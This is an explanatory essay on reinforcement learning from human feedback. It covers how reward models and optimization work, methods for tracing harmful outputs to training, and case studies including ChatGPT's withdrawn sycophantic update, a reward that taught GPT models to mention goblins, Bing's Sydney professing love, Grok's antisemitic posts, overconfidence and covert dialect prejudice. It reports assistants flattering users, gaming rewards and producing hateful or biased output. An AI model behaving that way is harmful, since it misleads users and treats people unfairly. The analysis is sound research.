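# Harmful Outputs of Language Models Trained with RLHF, and the Limits of Human Preference Feedback

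## How human preferences are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments by giving each answer a single score, and the developer then trains the first model to write answers that score highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT in 2022, and other large developers of chat assistants, including Anthropic and Meta, have used it too. Assistants trained this way have flattered their users, supported delusions and stated falsehoods with confidence. The training is more to blame for some kinds of harm than for others, and judging how much requires some understanding of what each stage does.

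### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. A model at this stage continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the day of the week 2009 began on. From the same words, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

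Part of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers, which people used to write and other models now mostly generate, and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. But each example includes only one answer, so it doesn't show which of two passable answers people would prefer, or which answers to avoid. The fine-tuned model then serves as the base policy, the starting point for optimization against human judgments.

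### From comparisons to a score

Developers train on human preferences because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most questions. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from ChatGPT and one from Claude. A reader may well have a favorite, but no fact settles which is better. Choosing between two answers is also far easier than writing a good one, so developers pay raters to read a prompt with two or more answers and mark the one they prefer. An early Anthropic interface let raters show how strongly they preferred one answer over the other on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each rating to a simple choice before training. Preference data are therefore relative, and when both answers are wrong, the less wrong one is still recorded as preferred.

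From these records the developer fits a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer outputs one number where the original would output a next word. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

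P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and the chance climbs toward 1 as A's lead grows. Read the other way, the score gap equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% majority gives a gap of about 2.2.

For each comparison, the training procedure computes the probability that the reward model's current scores assign to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of that probability. If raters prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, the adjustments toward A and toward B cancel out when A's score is about 0.85 higher than B's.

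Only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predicted choices. The gap between two scores depends on how consistently raters pick one answer over the other, not on why they pick it. If 70% of raters prefer an answer for its friendlier opening line, the gap is 0.85, the same as if 70% prefer an answer because it leaves out a dangerous drug dose.

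### Optimizing against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer no longer needs a person to judge every answer. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats, many thousands of times. Without some restraint it would push the model toward whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for straying from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical analysis of the method, write the quantity to maximize as

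expected reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base policy)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each answer the new model writes has a ratio, which is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the base policy. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the new model always gives an answer that the base policy gave half the time, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69. If the base policy gave that answer once in a thousand tries, the divergence is about 6.9.

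The number β sets the optimization strength. A large β makes the penalty cheap and lets training chase reward, while a small one holds the model close to where it started. (Many authors, Lambert among them, multiply the penalty by β, so that a large β means weak optimization.)

This problem has an exact solution. For each possible answer y,

new(y) = base(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base policy gives only two answers to some prompt, A and B, equally often, and the reward gap is the 0.85 from before. At β = 1 the trained model gives A 70% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 2 it gives A 84% of the time, and at β = 5, 99%. A fairly modest majority among raters can thus become near-uniform behavior in the model, and the answer that three raters in ten preferred all but vanishes.

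The solution also only reweights the answers the base policy can already give. If A started at 1% and B at 99%, even β = 5 would raise A to only 41%, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues treat this solution as an ideal that the usual algorithms approximate when they run nearly to convergence on a flexible enough model.

The same scores can also steer answers without further training. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N answers from the base policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. N serves the same purpose as β above. If A and B are equally likely and N is four, the system returns B only when all four draws are B, which happens one time in sixteen. Selection depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the gap, so a reward model that has learned a 51% majority gives the same results as one that has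 learned a 90% majority.

Developers also fine-tune models on answers selected in this way, a technique called rejection sampling. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, is another common shortcut. It has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### Where the judgments come from

Paid raters are the original source of preference data. They work from written instructions, often after a screening test. They mostly judge answers to prompts somebody else wrote, so they have to guess what that person wanted.

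Many products collect users' reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some also have users choose the better of two answers shown side by side. Users know what they wanted, but they follow no instructions and aren't paid to check facts. The choice between answers can also be almost meaningless. Lambert shows a case in which ChatGPT offered two answers with nearly the same content.

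The third source is a language model that compares two answers, usually using a written principle, and picks one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented large-scale use of such AI feedback. How far this feedback can replace human ratings is still unsettled. A reward model can learn from any of these sources, and its scores do not show which one supplied the data.

### InstructGPT and the case for the method

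RLHF began in 2017 with Atari games and simulated robots, and researchers soon applied it to summarizing text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a study from OpenAI, made it a standard way to build assistants. Its starting point was that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making models bigger does not by itself close that gap.

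To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers of its API. The fine-tuning stage used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. OpenAI ran the whole procedure on GPT-3 models of three sizes.

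Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. The largest reinforcement learning run took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3.

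Some harms became less common. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as small but significant, although the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

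The toxicity results were much weaker. The team gave the models a standard set of text openings, some of them already offensive, and measured the toxicity of the continuations with an automatic scorer and human raters. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic in the human evaluation, but raters also liked its answers least, possibly because they were very short. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, which check whether a model assigns a higher probability to one of two paired sentences. The instruction to be respectful made its score worse, though the team suspects this may reflect greater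 certainty whether or not the output followed a stereotype.

During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful. It told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Given those instructions, it makes sense that the model became better at doing what the prompt said, which lowers toxicity when the prompt asks for respect and raises it when the prompt asks for abuse. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the model toward the preferences of a particular group, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. Most comparisons were judged by just one contractor, and contractors who judged the same answers agreed only about 73% of the time.

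### Several reward signals at once

ChatGPT followed later in 2022, and OpenAI's announcement described its training as the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection. Developers have since expanded their training methods, and for mathematics and code they now rely on verifiable rewards, which come from checking a final answer or running a program's tests, without human judgment. Lambert describes human preferences as one of several components, with most influence over style and over qualities that are hard to specify. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, finished training its R1 reasoning model with a round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests.

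OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare first-hand account of how a company combines reward signals, published after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. To update a ChatGPT model, OpenAI takes a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses from people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the weights shape the model's behavior. The withdrawn update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

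A developer can change how an assistant behaves without collecting new ratings, by changing how much the existing ones count. When a current assistant gives a harmful answer, human preference data are one of several possible causes.

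## How to tell whether preference training caused a harmful output

Preference training comes late in a model's development. A finished assistant still has behaviors it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, and the company that deploys it adds instructions, search results and an interface. Any of these can cause a harmful answer.

### Induced harm, residual harm and other causes

An induced harm is a harmful behavior that preference training made more frequent. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 was an induced harm, because a new reward based on users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons helped cause it.

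A residual harm is a harmful behavior that existed before preference training and remained after it. For example, GPT-3 made things up on tasks such as summarizing a document, and InstructGPT still did so after preference training, though about half as often.

Training multiplies the probability of each of the base policy's answers by e^(β × r) and then rescales. The share of harmful answers therefore rises if their average value of e^(β × r) is higher than the average over all the base policy's answers, and falls if it is lower. Suppose a base policy flatters the user in 10% of its answers to a prompt and answers plainly in the rest. If 70% of raters prefer the flattering answer, training raises its share to 21% at β = 1 and to 38% at β = 2. If 70% prefer the plain answer, flattery falls to about 5% at β = 1, and that 5% is a residual harm. If raters split evenly, flattery stays at 10%.

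A behavior can become more common on some prompts and less common on others, as toxicity did in InstructGPT. Calling toxicity induced or residual therefore means little without specifying the prompts.

Other harmful outputs have causes outside the training. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's messages. An operator who tells an assistant not to worry about giving offense may get offensive answers from an otherwise polite model. Retrieved text can also cause harm, as when an assistant searches the web and repeats a false claim from a page it found. A company may design its product to allow conversations so long that the model loses track of which question it is answering. Some users set out to manipulate the model, for instance by having it play a criminal who explains how to commit a crime.

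### Three tests

Three tests can help to identify an induced harm. From weakest to strongest, they are comparing checkpoints, auditing the reward and removing the reward.

To test whether preference training caused a harmful output, a tester can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The tester gives the same prompts to the checkpoints from before and after preference training, with the same system prompt and settings, and counts the harmful answers. If the count rises by more than chance would explain, preference training made the harm more frequent. The comparison can't show which of several rewards was responsible, or whether any rater wanted the result.

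The model that had been through supervised fine-tuning alone is a better baseline for InstructGPT than GPT-3 is. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 by both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a difference in their outputs could come from either stage. Comparing one commercial release with the next is worse still, since the developer may have changed the pretraining, fine-tuning data, rewards and system prompt all at once. Rare harms also require many samples. A tester would need more than 200,000 answers from each checkpoint to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level).

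In a reward audit, the tester collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the harmful behavior and one without, and scores both with the reward signal. If the harmful answers score higher on average, training toward that signal will tend to produce more of them. Researchers have measured such differences for sycophantic answers. The audit narrows the search to a particular reward, which a checkpoint comparison can't do.

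But a higher score shows only that there was an incentive. Other rewards with more weight may have favored the opposite behavior, or the base policy may never have given such answers, leaving nothing to reinforce. The flattering answers may also differ in some other way that raises their score, such as being longer. A careful tester would therefore take one answer, add or delete the flattery, and leave the rest unchanged.

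The strongest evidence comes from retraining the same base policy without the suspect reward, keeping everything else unchanged, and checking whether the behavior becomes rarer. If it does, the reward contributed to the behavior. If it doesn't, the reward may still have contributed, because another training signal can favor the same behavior. The test requires a second training run, and a company in a hurry to fix a product will usually change several things at once. The test also can't distinguish a reward fitted to human ratings from one produced by a language model.

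Causes outside the training are much easier to remove. Anyone who controls the product can delete a line from the system prompt or switch off web search, then ask the same questions again. Outsiders can rarely run any of these tests on a commercial assistant because they have no access to its earlier checkpoints or its rewards, so they depend on what the company publishes.

### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

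OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit was harmless, but the paper is one of the most detailed accounts a company has published of what caused a model's behavior.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, when OpenAI checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few outputs asked the team to include them in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" appeared 175% more often than before GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The comparison between releases didn't show the cause, and the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

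Mentions of "goblin" jumped more with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most of them came from "Nerdy," one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language," and OpenAI thinks this explains part of the quirk. But mentions of goblins seemed to become more common from one model to the next, so the company also suspected the training.

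OpenAI then ran what was in effect a reward audit. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it took answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were. Because OpenAI matched the answers only by task, the reward may have favored the words themselves or a playful style that tended to include them. In either case, training on this reward would make the model use the words more often.

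OpenAI also compared many checkpoints from the training run, counting mentions in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups, even though the reward applied only when the prompt was present. The prompt can't explain the rise in answers written without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had carried over from the Nerdy training, which is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

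The habit also got into the data for later models. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and when OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 it found many goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

This recycling makes it harder to tell induced outputs from residual ones. If a model learns to mention goblins from its fine-tuning examples, the habit is already in the base policy when preference training begins, and a checkpoint comparison on that model alone would class it as residual. Yet the examples contain goblins because an earlier model was rewarded for mentioning them. A developer who trains on model-written answers has to trace a habit back through previous models to find where it began.

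OpenAI's evidence is weakest on whether removing the suspected cause reduces the behavior. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. But this removed a system prompt without changing the model's training, so the drop shows only how much the prompt contributed. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

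OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It did not report results from a model trained after those changes. Even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, that would not show which change had worked, because OpenAI made both. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI relied on an instruction that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

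Together, the audit and the tracking are good evidence that a reward caused much of the increase. They don't show that human raters were responsible, because OpenAI describes a reward for a style but does not say whether people, a language model or both supplied the scores. The goblin case does show that a reward meant for one setting can change a model's behavior in others, so a developer who rewards warmth or agreeableness in one personality has reason to check the others.

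### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft released a preview of its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot known inside the company as Sydney, in February 2023. Soon after, in a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). It is unclear whether Microsoft had used RLHF by then, though people still cite the episode as a failure of RLHF.

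Microsoft first attributed the outputs to the conversations users had with the model. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, it wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It added that the model sometimes reflected the tone of users' messages, and that users could provoke it into replies Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft also reported in the post that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, so overall approval didn't show what happened in long chats. In a second post with the same title, it announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day.

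On this account, the causes were product design and, in some cases, deliberate provocation. The limit could end a conversation before the point where trouble usually began, but it didn't change the model's weights. The account also doesn't explain why a confused model would declare its love instead of, say, repeating a search result.

In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, according to Fortune (2023). It is less clear how Microsoft had trained that version. Microsoft's April account of its safety measures, *The new Bing* (2023), covers tests by experts who tried to provoke harmful answers, instructions to the model, search results, filters for harmful content and the limit on conversation turns, but does not mention RLHF. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes a Wall Street Journal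 report that OpenAI had advised against adding GPT-4 to Bing without further training. Some outside commentators concluded that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on supervised fine-tuning, because the chatbot's repetitiveness and tendency to escalate reminded them of a model that simply continues text.

There is also evidence that Microsoft used RLHF. Charles Duhigg, writing later in The New Yorker with sources at Microsoft, described hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4, and called the technique RLHF. His account does not make clear whether this happened before the February launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote on Twitter on March 1 that a new choice of chat modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models," among other changes. Microsoft was therefore using RLHF within weeks of the launch, though it may have started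 only after the harmful outputs appeared.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Parakhin said the team had put a lot of effort into shaping Sydney's personality, having learned that a chatbot should be polite but slightly edgy because "that draws people in." Parakhin did not say what kind of training produced this personality. An earlier version of Sydney, released in India, ran on a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, not an OpenAI model, and some of its users had already complained that the chatbot was gaslighting them. If those complaints describe the same behavior, a fault specific to early GPT-4 can't fully explain it.

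Microsoft has not made public the facts needed to classify Bing's behavior. If the launch model had no RLHF, its behavior was neither an induced harm nor a residual one, because no preference training had caused it or failed to remove it. If workers had already compared the model's answers and favored an edgy character, preference training could well have induced the harm. OpenAI's reported warning and the gap in Microsoft's account make it somewhat more likely that the model had little or no RLHF, but this is too uncertain for Bing to count as evidence of what preference training does or of what happens without it.

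### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without being prompted to. xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening and later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

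According to xAI, a software update late on July 7 put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. The company ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing the effect, and found three lines at fault. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The other two were instructions to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to write engaging, humanlike replies. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

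This removal test on a system prompt is good evidence about what triggered the episode. xAI gave no counts of bad replies with and without each line, but the timing also fits, since the posts appeared within a day of the update. Retrieved text also contributed, because the instructions caused the harmful replies by making Grok imitate what other people had written.

xAI went further and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model," in a statement that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. That is a fair description of what changed on July 7, when the company altered the instructions and left the weights alone. It is much less convincing as an account of why the model responded to those instructions by praising Hitler. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Nazis, and many people would read them as a request for blunt,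 informal replies.

Musk's own comments suggest that the model itself contributed. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts," and instruction tuning and preference training usually increase compliance. Three days later, according to Maginative (2025), Musk described spending several hours on the system prompt and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." A foundation model is the general model underneath a product, so Musk was blaming material Grok had learned before anyone wrote the system prompt. If Musk was right, the system prompt brought out a tendency that later training had failed to remove, which would make the output a residual harm with an outside trigger.

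Neither Musk's posts nor xAI's explanation includes the comparison that would distinguish these possibilities. xAI could give the three lines and the same X threads to Grok as it was before preference training and to the finished model, then count each model's antisemitic replies. If the finished model produced more, preference training would have made Grok easier to lead into hatred. If it produced a similar number or fewer, the problem would have begun earlier, in pretraining or fine-tuning.

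## Harmful outputs on record other than flattery

For some harmful behaviors, researchers have compared the same model before and after assistant training, a comparison that is missing for Bing and Grok. Overconfidence is the best measured of these behaviors.

### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and a user who relies on its confidence will trust it too much.

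The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, typically ten of them, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, 0.10, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

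A tester can measure a model's confidence by looking at the probability it assigns to each answer letter on a multiple-choice question, by asking it to state a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. These methods can give very different results. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities.

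OpenAI reported the best-known case of a model becoming less calibrated after reinforcement learning in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the model's expected calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI calculated both figures from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters.

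Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same comparison on MMLU for six newer models with public weights. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained → assistant | ECE, pretrained → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
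| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

A small part of the increase comes from the chat format, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Without those markers, the assistants' ECE was on average 0.13 higher than that of the pretrained models, and the markers added another 0.03. In another experiment, the team gave each assistant a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The assistants' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. Moving the answer into the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

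The table can't show which stage of training caused the damage, because the assistants had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and later stages. To separate the stages for one model, Mistral-7B, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared the pretrained version, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

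In an earlier study of LLaMA-7B, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions worsened calibration, especially when another model had written the examples, and that RLHF did little further harm. The two studies used different models, training algorithms and measures of confidence, so either stage may be the main cause of poor calibration in a given assistant.

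However, there is a good theoretical reason to suspect that the preference stage causes miscalibration. Pretraining penalizes a model for being miscalibrated. If the model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining is likely to make such an easy improvement. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but optimizing for reward doesn't, and the formula for the trained model shows how miscalibration can result.

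Suppose a calibrated base policy answers a set of questions with two possible answers each. It gives its top answer 70% of the time on every question, and that answer is right on 70% of the questions. Suppose also that the reward model scores the top answer 0.85 higher each time, which is plausible because the reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model and may favor the same answers. Training at β = 1 raises the top answer's share to 84%, and β = 2 raises it to 93%. The top answers don't change, so they are still right on only 70% of the questions.

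This calculation does not require a human rater, and experiments without human raters show the same effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on classification tasks, using pairs that matched the correct label as the preferred response with a random wrong label as the rejected one. Calibration deteriorated, although supervised training on the correct labels had produced well-calibrated confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, also made models more overconfident. The preference data in the Mistral comparison also came from GPT-4 rather than human raters. Overconfidence is therefore an induced harm where the preference stage causes it, but it can arise without human raters, who may still add to it if they favor answers that sound sure.

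The tests that developers compete on also reward guessing. On most of them, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that is only 10% sure still does better on average by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

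Recent models are still overconfident, though some are much less so. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions, and models must state their confidence in each answer. Its calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. When the test came out, models got under 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late 2026, the errors reported for the top ten ranged from 20 to 57. Han (2025) had already noticed a significant drop with two OpenAI models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*

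Some of that improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that always claims to be certain has an error of 100 minus its accuracy, so its error falls as it answers more questions correctly. The leading model gets 55% right and has an error of 39, compared with 45 for an always-certain model of equal accuracy. The second model gets 47% right and has an error of 20, compared with about 54, so only the second shows much ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

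The absolute figures should also be read with some caution, because the organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for confident mistakes. Some of the answer key may also be wrong. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page on Kris Yotam's wiki cites an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gave the correct answer to one of these questions would be scored as confidently wrong.

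*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) tested six leading models on picking out the answer written by a teenager and had them state how sure they were. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence varied widely between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had answered. The study covered only one narrow, unusual task, but it gives a reason to test stated percentages on the kind of question at hand before treating them as probabilities.

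### Prejudice against speakers of a dialect

Overconfidence became worse during training. Prejudice against speakers of African American English seems to have come through it more or less unchanged.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024; later published in Nature) adapted the matched-guise experiment, which sociolinguists have used since 1960. In such an experiment, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. The listeners learn nothing else about the speakers, so a difference in the judgments reflects attitudes to the way of speaking.

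For language models, the team replaced the recordings with text. One set contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standardized American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream." The researchers inserted each version into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. They repeated this with several wordings of the prompt. Because the paired tweets mean the same thing and the prompt never mentions race, any consistent difference comes from the dialect. A second set of 2,000 tweets in each dialect, not matched in meaning, was more realistic but less controlled, and it gave similar results overall.

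The team tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It compared the results with a series of studies, the first from 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any the studies had recorded for African Americans. Yet when the prompt named African Americans, most of the models gave more positive adjectives than participants in any of the studies had. The five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African Americans were "passionate," "intelligent," "ambitious," "artistic" and "brilliant." For speakers of the dialect, they were "suspicious," "aggressive," "loud," "rude" and "ignorant."

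The same prejudice affected decisions in hypothetical cases. When asked to match speakers with occupations, the models linked African American English less with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist or professor, and more with jobs such as cook, soldier or guard. In imaginary trials where a statement by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standardized English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standardized English. These results show that wording with no bearing on guilt can change a model's decision, though they don't predict real verdicts because no court decides cases this way.

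The team tested whether a general bias against dialects or against nonstandard spelling explained the results, and concluded that neither did. Individual features of African American English, such as the use of "be" for habitual actions, were enough to evoke the stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues measured the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They scored the models' adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from −0.2 to 1.0. When the prompts differed only in dialect, it went from −1.1 to −1.0, a change well within what chance could produce. The gap between the models' overt and dialect-based associations more than doubled, entirely because the overt ones became more positive.

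This evidence suggests that dialect prejudice persists after training with human feedback, but it comes from comparing two releases, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, that differed in other ways too, including their pretraining data. The test was small enough to miss a modest change in either direction. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training teaches models to hide their racism. Their results also fit a more limited explanation, that training improved only the answers to prompts that mention race.

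Human raters could penalize overt racism while missing covert prejudice. They would mark down an insulting generalization about Black people, but would have no reason to object when a model says that the person who wrote a tweet would make a good cook. The prejudice shows only when that response is compared with another, in which the model recommends the writer of the translated tweet for a professorship. Hofmann and colleagues add that developers filter overt racism out of pretraining data and test for it, but did neither for covert prejudice.

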